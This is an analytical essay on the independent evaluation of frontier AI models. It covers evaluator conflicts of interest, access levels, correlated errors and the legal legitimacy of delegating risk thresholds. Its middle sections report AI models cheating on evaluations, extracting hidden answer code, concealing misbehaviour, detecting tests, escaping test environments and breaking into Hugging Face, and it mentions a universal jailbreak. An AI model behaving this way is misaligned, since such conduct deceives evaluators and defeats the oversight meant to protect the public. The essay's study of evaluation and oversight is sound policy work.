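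Random assignment also needs a large pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. There are now so few qualified AI evaluators that a company could often guess which one it would be assigned. A fixed fee is also a problem, because an AI evaluation has no natural end. An evaluator paid the same for two weeks of work as for six has a reason to stop after two.

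The plants also faced a greater threat of penalties than AI companies currently do. The researchers linked 8,627 inspections in Gujarat to 4,269 actions by the regulator, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. More honest reports made plants cleaner because the regulator acted on them. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, so a legal duty to admit evaluators would also need enforcement.

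The experiment changed how auditors got work and pay, but it didn't test what happens when an auditor hopes for a job at the plant, shares its managers' outlook or depends on its computers.

### Which remedies close which routes

| Remedy | What it limits | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden payments and donors | Unspoken hopes and shared outlook | Low |
| Cooling-off period | Quick moves to a tested company | Jobs after the period ends | Fewer recruits |
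| Random assignment | A company's choice of a lenient evaluator | Access, jobs and outlook | Needs a large pool of evaluators |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on one company's payments | Pressure from the industry as a whole | Needs a law and an administrator |
| Several funders | Dependence on one donor | Donors who think alike | More time spent raising money |
| Repeating a sample of tests | False or careless results, whatever the cause | Tests that depend on the tester's skill | A second competent team |
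| Legal right of access | Dependence on a company's goodwill | Payment, jobs and outlook | Enforcement and tight security |

Disclosure should come first because it takes little effort, but a list of names isn't enough. Evaluators could publish the percentage of income from each large source, the approximate value of free computing, and any job talks with a company they are testing. Some of this is sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely held, and applies them both to technical secrets and to information about funding and relationships with AI companies. A regulator could receive the full details in confidence and publish a summary.

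Cooling-off periods directly address capture through job prospects, but von Knebel warns that they make it harder to attract talented people. A ban only on jobs at the tested company would deter fewer of them.

Pooled fees would stop a company from punishing its own evaluator, but companies could still jointly press for cheaper or faster evaluations. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing. According to von Knebel, approvals have become faster under this arrangement, and more drugs have been withdrawn for safety reasons. The fees may not be the cause, but an AI fund would still need a budget that companies can't renegotiate whenever they dislike the results.

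Several funders protect a group only if they would not all leave for the same reason. METR's mix of foundations, individuals and public bodies looks safer in this respect than GovAI's shorter list. But public money carries a risk too, because an evaluator with an AI Office contract may hesitate to criticise the office.

The usual financial remedies don't give an evaluator a right to access the model. For that, a regulator has to use its own legal powers and appoint the evaluator to act on its behalf, as the European Commission now can. Shared outlook is harder still to regulate, because a regulator can't forbid experts from agreeing. It can at least have people with different training repeat some of the work, which would also catch mistakes unrelated to money.

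## What outside evaluators miss

An evaluator with no financial or personal tie to an AI company can still miss a danger in the company's model (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). False negatives are harder to correct, because a company will usually dispute a false alarm, while nobody has an obvious reason to challenge a reassuring report.

### Model access, documents and time

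*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators send prompts and read the answers and the model's written reasoning, including for versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly outlines, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics left out of its training | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
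| 2 | They can also see how likely each word was and retrain the model on their own data | Detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | They can also examine and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

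The main weakness of level 1 is that nobody can try every prompt. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks it 1,000 times has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing that answer, but among millions of users somebody will get it. At level 2 the evaluator can use the word probabilities to estimate how often such an answer would appear, without waiting for one. Retraining can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

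At level 3, researchers studying openly available models have found dangerous behaviour that prompts missed entirely. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried these methods on a company's closed model. More documents can't always substitute for these methods. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find with prompts alone, even with the full training data.

Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. METR had longer with GPT-5, getting four weeks of access before its release. A drawback of longer access is that the company may keep changing the model during testing.

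Evaluators who lack a company's documents can make a different kind of mistake. If a model refuses a question about viruses, it may be unable to answer or it may be following instructions to refuse, and an evaluator who can't see the instructions may confuse the two. Documents can also expose errors in a company's own evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Among other problems, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

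The three access levels are the researchers' own reading of a vague rule. They relied on public information, so some companies may privately give more access than they assumed. Companies have a reason to hesitate before sharing word probabilities, which can help someone work out a model's size and design. The AI Office can legally demand level 3 access, but it would need people who know how to use it.

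### What evaluators could not rule out

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The strongest independent evidence was therefore about safeguards OpenAI had already changed.

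Two months later METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

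| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR's own test produced no figures that it considered robust, so it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. It concluded from these that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

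The same report describes a problem that better scoring wouldn't solve. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which the AI Security Institute calls an important limitation of its own work. METR says that outsiders can't determine through ordinary pre-release tests whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

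METR warned readers that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The same groups in several roles

Public records show a few organisations working for governments, testing or advising companies, and developing the methods that both use.

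| Group | Work for governments | Work with AI companies | Influence on rules and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological tests for the US centre and the AI Office | Licenses tests to several leading companies and assesses models before release | Author of a virology test that the Commission will use |
| METR | Contract with the AI Office; funding from the UK institute | Works inside Anthropic; has an agreement with OpenAI | Developed the time-horizon measure |
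| GovAI | Subcontractor on the EU's CBRN tests | Advises on safety policies | One of its directors helped draft the EU code |
| SaferAI | Partner on the EU's CBRN tests; reviewed the UK institute's methods | None in these records | Develops risk models |

If a company, an American official and a European official all relied on SecureBio's virology test, they could appear to have separate evidence about a model when they had used the same questions.

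The overlap also exists within single projects. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a consortium that will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and model assessments. If the consortium's experts overlook a way of making a weapon when they write the threat model, they probably won't write a test for it, and the assessment won't mention it.

Some of the people who wrote the rules now help explain how to meet them. The EU code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it exactly. A GovAI researcher co-wrote the paper that proposes the three levels of access. The later paper on embedded evaluation by Charnock and colleagues cites the code as a sign that outside evaluation is becoming more important. Two of its authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the code. This isn't improper, and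 people who know the code well are useful guides to it, but their agreement with the code is weak evidence that it is right.

Different suppliers can also use the same method. According to the notice from AISI, the UK institute's chemistry contract pays for test questions and expert baselines, which are also a large part of SecureBio's work for the EU. If written answers are a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory, both governments' evaluations will have the same weakness. Uplift studies, which measure what people achieve with a model's help, could reveal it, but the AI Office has to order them separately.

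The pool is wider in some subjects than in others. The American centre found five suppliers for its chemical and biological tests, including Signature Science (2025), and Britain's largest evaluation contract drew 18 bids. Chemical and biological defence is an old field with many specialists. Research on loss of control is new, so the overlap is probably most serious there, and a regulator would have the most trouble finding a second opinion.

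### How shared errors add up

A simple example shows why this matters. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows how often AI evaluators miss a danger.

Suppose three evaluators test a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all use the same method and miss the danger only because of a flaw in that method, they miss it together, so the chance is 20%.

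Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared method can't detect this danger. In the other 90% of cases, each evaluator independently has a one-in-nine chance of missing it through carelessness or bad luck. Each evaluator's overall chance of missing it is still 20%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

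If three evaluators each miss a danger 20% of the time, a regulator who assumes their errors are independent would expect all three to miss it about once in 125 cases. When they share a method, the true rate in this example is about once in ten. Hiring seven more evaluators with the same method would hardly help, because the chance that all of them miss the danger can't fall below 10%. Two evaluators whose different methods made their errors independent would both miss it only 4% of the time, so they would protect the regulator better than ten who share a method.

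### Which risks get tested

Even a perfect test covers only the risk it was designed for. METR's report on GPT-5 lists several risks that METR didn't assess, including misuse, CBRN abilities, persuasion and the effects of widespread use. A headline saying that METR had evaluated GPT-5 would have been true, but readers could easily have assumed that the evaluation covered those risks too.

People who would put catastrophes first argue that nobody can undo a pandemic, and that it would kill people who never chose to use AI. By contrast, a court can order an employer to compensate applicants whom its software wrongly rejected, and the developer can fix the software. There are also few enough of the most capable models to test them all. In their later paper, Charnock and colleagues give similar reasons for starting with the risks from AI companies' use of their own models. They say these risks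 are urgent and can appear unexpectedly, and point to pilots in which outsiders assessed them successfully.

The AI Office's tender roughly follows these priorities. The lots for CBRN threats, cyber offence and loss of control receive 70% of the money for the five risk areas, while sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination, receive 15%.

Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of testing misses harms that depend on where people use a model. They cite earlier research that found most evaluations measured what text models can do, while few covered how people interact with them or their wider effects on society. Language matters too. The safety institutes found that automated graders often did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

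*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how such everyday harms are evaluated. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly.

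Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Only about 8% of the reports published with models mentioned working conditions. Companies evidently could report environmental costs, but such reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One of the ten developer representatives the researchers interviewed called the environment "a touchy subject". Another said that bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate.

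The difference between the two averages probably exaggerates how much better the outsiders are. The researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for these subjects, so those studies were likely to cover them, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the test was.

Reuel and colleagues found plenty of outside research on bias and offensive content, which anyone can study by prompting a model. The worst gaps were in subjects such as energy use and labour, where only the developer has the data, and in models from outside the United States and China. Their survey doesn't show that research on catastrophes crowds out work on everyday harms. They left out reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo because these dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity, so they couldn't compare the attention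 each kind of risk receives.

The two sides of this dispute also overlap. Reuel led the survey of social impacts and co-wrote the paper that starts with companies' internal use of AI. It makes sense to want both kinds of evaluation, because they need different evidence. Evaluators have to look for a catastrophic ability before release, while many everyday errors show up only where people use the model. But it is hard to divide a small budget and a small number of evaluators between them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should set the criteria rather than leave that choice to verifiers.

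### Catching the errors

The arithmetic is a reason to add a second team that uses a different method. One team could try to get dangerous answers through prompts while another retrains the model or examines its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues also recommend, in their later paper, using several evaluation organisations where one lacks the necessary range of skills. A regulator could check how different two teams are by asking a company to plant known faults in a copy of a model. If both teams missed the same faults, the second would be adding little.

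Publishing a protocol, meaning the rules for running and scoring a test, lets outsiders look for flaws. Readers of METR's three estimates, for example, can see that one scoring decision changed the answer more than twentyfold. But evaluators can't publish everything. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes automated graders that imitate experts' judgements of AI answers about the news. The team publishes its standards and the way it checks the graders, but not the test questions, so outsiders can dispute the definition of a neutral answer but can't find a badly chosen question.

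Agreement among experts doesn't rule out a shared error. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts judge neutrality, and the experts' agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts with the same training could score higher and still share a mistake, which an automated grader would repeat in every answer it marked. The researchers try to reduce this risk by choosing experts with different professional and intellectual backgrounds.

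Incidents offer a way to check evaluators' earlier verdicts. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to have the right to run the models involved and study their training data.

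METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good candidate for such a check. In June, METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal models, and in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove METR wrong, because it had expressed confidence that OpenAI would detect catastrophic tendencies, not that OpenAI's test environments were secure. It would still be useful to know whether anything METR saw in June pointed to the weakness in those environments.

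Incident data also has gaps. The figure of 44 doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble. Companies also can't report what their monitors miss. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes a check on whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. For the rarest disasters, there may be no incidents to learn from until it is too late.

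Evaluators also need to be free to report that they don't have enough evidence, not just that they found nothing wrong. Apollo Research, quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, did this after preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

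METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate but still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. Its confidence came partly from evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

An inconclusive report has little force unless it triggers some further step. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without further experiments from Apollo, relying on other evidence, including its own alignment assessment, described in the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). If an inconclusive report has no consequences for a company, the company has little reason to give evaluators more time or better access. But automatically blocking the release would put evaluators under great pressure to reach a conclusion. A regulator could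 instead decide in advance that an inconclusive report leads to a longer test with deeper access, and that the company may release the model only to a limited group of users until the test is finished.

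## Who gave outside experts the right to decide

Before a company releases a new model, someone has to decide how much help with making a biological weapon is too much. Outside evaluators can measure that help, but even perfect accuracy would not give them any special right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### How a threshold can hide a value judgement

Suppose a regulator orders an uplift study of an AI model with 200 people who have no laboratory training. Two of the 100 people working without the model complete a dangerous laboratory step, compared with six of the 100 who use it. (These numbers are invented.) The rise from 2% to 6% is a factual finding that another team could check by repeating the study. How many people would attempt an attack and how many would fail at later steps are also factual questions, but they are much harder to answer.

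No study can show whether an AI model increases the risk of a biological attack by too much. The same model may help thousands of researchers develop vaccines, and people disagree about how much of that benefit they would give up to make an attack less likely. An attack could also start an epidemic that kills people in countries that had no say in the model's release.

Choosing a threshold can settle a factual question and a value judgment at the same time. The AI Office's contractors develop thresholds with officials in workshops. If a model triples a beginner's chance of success, it fails when the participants set the threshold at tripling but passes when they set it at quadrupling. The experts might prefer quadrupling for a technical reason, perhaps because their test can't reliably detect smaller effects. They would still have accepted a tripling on the public's behalf, and the officials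 who adopt the figure may think it is purely technical.

Statistical conventions can have the same effect. With groups this small, the difference between two and six successes could easily be chance, so a report that used the usual 5% test would find no significant uplift. The test limits false discoveries, but a regulator may think a missed danger far worse than a false alarm. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgements, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

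Experts can make the choice of threshold visible by reporting the result with its uncertainty and estimating how each possible threshold would affect safety and useful research. An official can then choose one and defend it. Kalkar and colleagues want licensed verifiers to take a similar approach. They call verifiers' findings "evidence, not verdicts" and want lawmakers to define which risks need checking. Connecticut sets the risk standards itself, while Ohio's bill would let each verifier choose which risks to assess.

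### What makes a decision legitimate

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two grounds for accepting a government's decisions. Decisions have what he called input legitimacy when they reflect what people want, usually because people elected the decision-makers, and output legitimacy when they solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy in a 2013 article on the EU, which depends on how officials reach a decision, including whether they are accountable, work openly and listen to the people affected.

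Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak representation, and vice versa. A good procedure can't replace either, but a closed or corrupt one can discredit an otherwise sound decision.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) is about how experts should give advice. An issue advocate argues for one option, which narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out several options with their consequences and lets someone else choose. In Pielke's example, people who see a tornado coming all want to survive, so information about its path nearly settles what they should do. He contrasts this with abortion, a dispute that no fact would settle.

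The bioweapon decision resembles both. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, but people disagree about how much useful science to give up to make one slightly less likely.

| Ground for legitimacy | EU scientific panel | Contractor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and representation | Elected legislators created it, but members represent nobody | Officials choose it and answer for its work | Lawmakers set up the licence, but the company may choose the verifier |
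| Good results | Too new to judge | Hard to judge if the tests are secret | Hard to judge for rare disasters |
| Fair, open procedure | Public declarations and opinions; alerts may stay secret | Tender rules protect rival bidders more than the public | Depends on the law and on what the verifier publishes |
| Widening choices | An opinion can compare options; an alert calls for action | Can report on several thresholds if the contract asks for it | A pass or fail leaves one answer |

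The panel has the strongest claim to legitimacy on procedural grounds. A contractor gets nearly all its legitimacy from the officials who hired it, which is enough as long as those officials understand its reports well enough to reject one. The verifier has the weakest claim when a company selects it and passing its review gives the company legal protection, because neither voters nor officials have approved that particular judgement.

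Ten years without an AI-assisted epidemic might mean that the thresholds were right, or that nobody capable had tried to cause one. Good results are still the most tempting defence for all three, because people will forgive an expert a lot for keeping them safe.

### What European law lets the Commission hand over

The EU's main limit on delegation comes from a 1958 Court of Justice ruling. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the sums it had to pay and won. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because that would move responsibility to people the treaties never gave it to.

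The Court has since relaxed the doctrine somewhat. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling, because legislators had set detailed conditions for using the power. But that agency is a public body, and a private evaluator would probably face more suspicion.

Under this doctrine, a contractor can run a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers, but it couldn't have the final word on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A lower EU court made nearly the same distinction in 2002, in a case about Pfizer's antibiotics for animal feed. It held that scientists assess a risk, while the politically responsible institutions decide what level of risk is unacceptable. Those institutions may depart from the scientists' opinion if they give reasons.

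Most of the EU's arrangements cause little controversy because the Commission formally makes the decision. The scientific panel only advises, and the Commission decides what to do with an outside evaluator's report. Harmonised standards are more contentious. The Commission reviews them before they gain legal effect, but legal scholars disagree about whether this gives it enough control over the private committees that write them.

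### What American law lets the government hand over

In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving unsupervised power to private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their workers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

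The Court applied the same idea in June 2025. American telecoms carriers pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service affordable, and a private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set the carriers' payments. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the FCC kept all decision-making authority and relied on the nonprofit only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

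The challengers had complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court answered that it was enough that the private body's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, however readily the agency gave it. This rule does not require officials to be competent to judge what they approve, so an AI regulator could adopt every threshold a contractor proposed even if none of its officials understood them.

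A private body that enforces rules has less certain legal authority. Congress let a private corporation write and enforce national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the law, so when people objected to a rule on horseshoes, it told them it could not question the corporation's policy. A federal appeals court found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

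In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rule-making but struck down the corporation's enforcement powers. The corporation could investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and go to court without the FTC's approval. The FTC could reverse a fine later, but the court thought that was too late. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the same powers, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the corporation to get its permission first. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to review the question, and their petitions were still pending in September.

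A federal law that licensed AI verifiers to report their findings would probably be safe under either ruling. A law that let a verifier block a model or fine its developer would be at risk, at least in the Fifth Circuit. Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority may raise a similar problem, because its decisions on access to company information would be final and legally binding. If that authority were a private body under federal law, it could force companies to hand over documents with no agency able to overrule it.

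Congress could make the authority public rather than private, but that would bring other duties. Courts have treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government even though its statute says it isn't. If courts treated an AI body the same way, its leaders might count as federal officers, and the Constitution restricts how federal officers are appointed.

### Balance and open meetings

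The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that a president or federal agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, if they include people from outside government. Their members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. They must normally announce their meetings, let the public attend and submit statements, and make their records available. Agencies can close a meeting to protect secrets. Some courts have refused to enforce the balance requirement because they see no clear standard for it.

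The Act has a large gap for contractors. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover an expert panel that had reviewed a government paper on the health effects of benzene, because a contractor had selected and managed the panel. The companies that write biological tests for the American centre can presumably also gather their experts in private. A committee under the Act would have to be balanced and discuss the bioweapon threshold largely in public, but an agency can get nearly the same advice through a contract without these duties.

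| Arrangement | Main limit | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel and Commission-appointed evaluators | Meroni | They may advise and test, but the Commission must decide |
| Harmonised standards | Meroni, though scholars dispute how it applies | The Commission has to review them |
| Federally licensed verifier | Private nondelegation | Reports are probably safe; power to punish is doubtful |
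| State-licensed verifier | State law and due process | The federal separation-of-powers limit doesn't apply |
| US federal advisory committee | Advisory committee law | Balanced members, open meetings |
| US agency's contractor | Agency must keep the decision | Usually no duty to meet in public |
| Evaluator hired by an AI company | None of these | The company sets the terms |

The last row covers much of the most important testing, including METR's work inside Anthropic. A company can give an evaluator as much or as little authority over the company's release as it likes, because the arrangement involves no transfer of government power.

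### What the public can see and contest

The EU has created a second advisory body, partly to hear from people other than technical experts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (2026), the members of this Advisory Forum come from academia, civil society and industry, including startups and smaller firms. Standards bodies and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats. The Forum advises on standards and other issues in applying the Act, and it must publish a yearly report.

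The Forum is more representative than the scientific panel but has less influence over dangerous models. It can't issue a qualified alert. The Commission has to consult the Forum on requests for new standards, so a disability group on the Forum could criticise one. But the group has no formal way to make the AI Office answer a warning within two weeks.

People outside both bodies have fewer options. When the Commission published its draft rules on evaluating models, Uuk objected that they included no duty to publish results, even in summary. They also gave researchers and civil society groups no formal way to submit evidence during a case, although EU competition law has one. A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. Uuk warned that these businesses may fear retaliation, such as higher prices or worse access, and asked the Commission to keep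 their names confidential.

Secret tests add to the difficulty because a citizen who thinks a model is too dangerous may never learn which threshold it passed, while a company facing a fine can at least argue for access to the evidence. The regulator could keep the test questions secret but publish the level of risk it accepts. For example, stating that a model may not triple a beginner's chance of success would not show an attacker how to succeed.

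The American public has even less information. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework has limits or, if it does, whether officials or outside experts set them.

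### Whom the public trusts

Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of independent experts, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose individual companies. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. When Gallup asked who should make the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together.

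Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, reports broader trust in experts. Its *AI Governance* puts trust in experts at 71% this spring, ahead of technology companies at 61%, federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%, and describes the trend as strengthening. But Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) put experts at 56% and the federal government at 35%, so experts' lead over government barely changed, from 21 points to 20. Trust in every group seems to have risen, though "federal government" and "federal agencies" may not mean the same thing to people.

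Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of licensed verifiers and 17% a negative one. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it calls these verifiers a key part of its work. Few people can have heard of the idea before, so their answers probably depended on how Fathom described it. Words such as "independent" and "expert-led" would make almost any organisation sound good.

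The polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,690 adults in June. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. In spring 2025, RAND researchers asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational and public-private partnerships. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have distrusted every option.

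| Poll | Commissioned or run by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Who should test AI for safety? | Experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fathom | Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Experts 71%, companies 61%, federal agencies 51% |
| Verasight | Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
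| Sargent and colleagues | RAND researchers | Whom would you trust most to run advanced AI? | "None of the above" most common |

These answers fit a division in which experts test and governments decide, but no poll asked about that division directly. Verasight reports no figure for experts on its question about who should have the final say, and the RAND survey didn't offer them as a choice. Of the countries compared in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI. Trust in experts may partly reflect distrust of everyone else, and it could fall once experts make unpopular decisions under their own names.

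### If experts don't judge, companies will

The best argument for delegating to outside experts is that AI companies would otherwise judge themselves. The EU's code of practice already lets companies define how much systemic risk is acceptable for their own models. Parliaments can't debate a new threshold every few months, and regulators are short of people who could write one. An outside expert with no model to sell, working under conflict-of-interest rules, is likely to be more impartial than a company that loses money every week its model is delayed. Many Americans would probably agree. In a Verasight poll, 43% said AI companies' own proposals for regulation mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public.

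This is a strong argument for letting outsiders measure the risk, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk to accept, because a government can make that decision without being able to run the tests. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident. Engineers then worked out what this meant for reactor design. The commissioners needed expert advice to choose a sensible figure, but they set it themselves, and the public could dispute it.

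Setting a risk limit is harder for AI, because nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic as well as engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor failure. A limit stated in deaths per year might leave evaluators so much room for interpretation that they would end up setting the real limit themselves. Officials could instead choose among thresholds that evaluators can measure, using the experts' estimates of the consequences of each. Anthropic's draft bill at least states its limit in deaths and dollars, which legislators can debate.

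Another objection is that experts may not be independent enough to replace companies' judgement. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and AI company staff share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". They accept that experts have values, but want any value choices to be explicit and open to challenge. Critics can more easily challenge an evaluator who says "I would accept a doubling, and here is why" than one who says the model passed.

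Delegation can also leave nobody responsible. If a model that passed testing later helps someone cause an epidemic, officials can say they followed the experts, who can say they only advised. A regulator can prevent this by having a named official sign off on the threshold and publish the reasons for it, including any disagreement among the advisers. That official would need to understand the advice well enough to defend it before a parliamentary committee.
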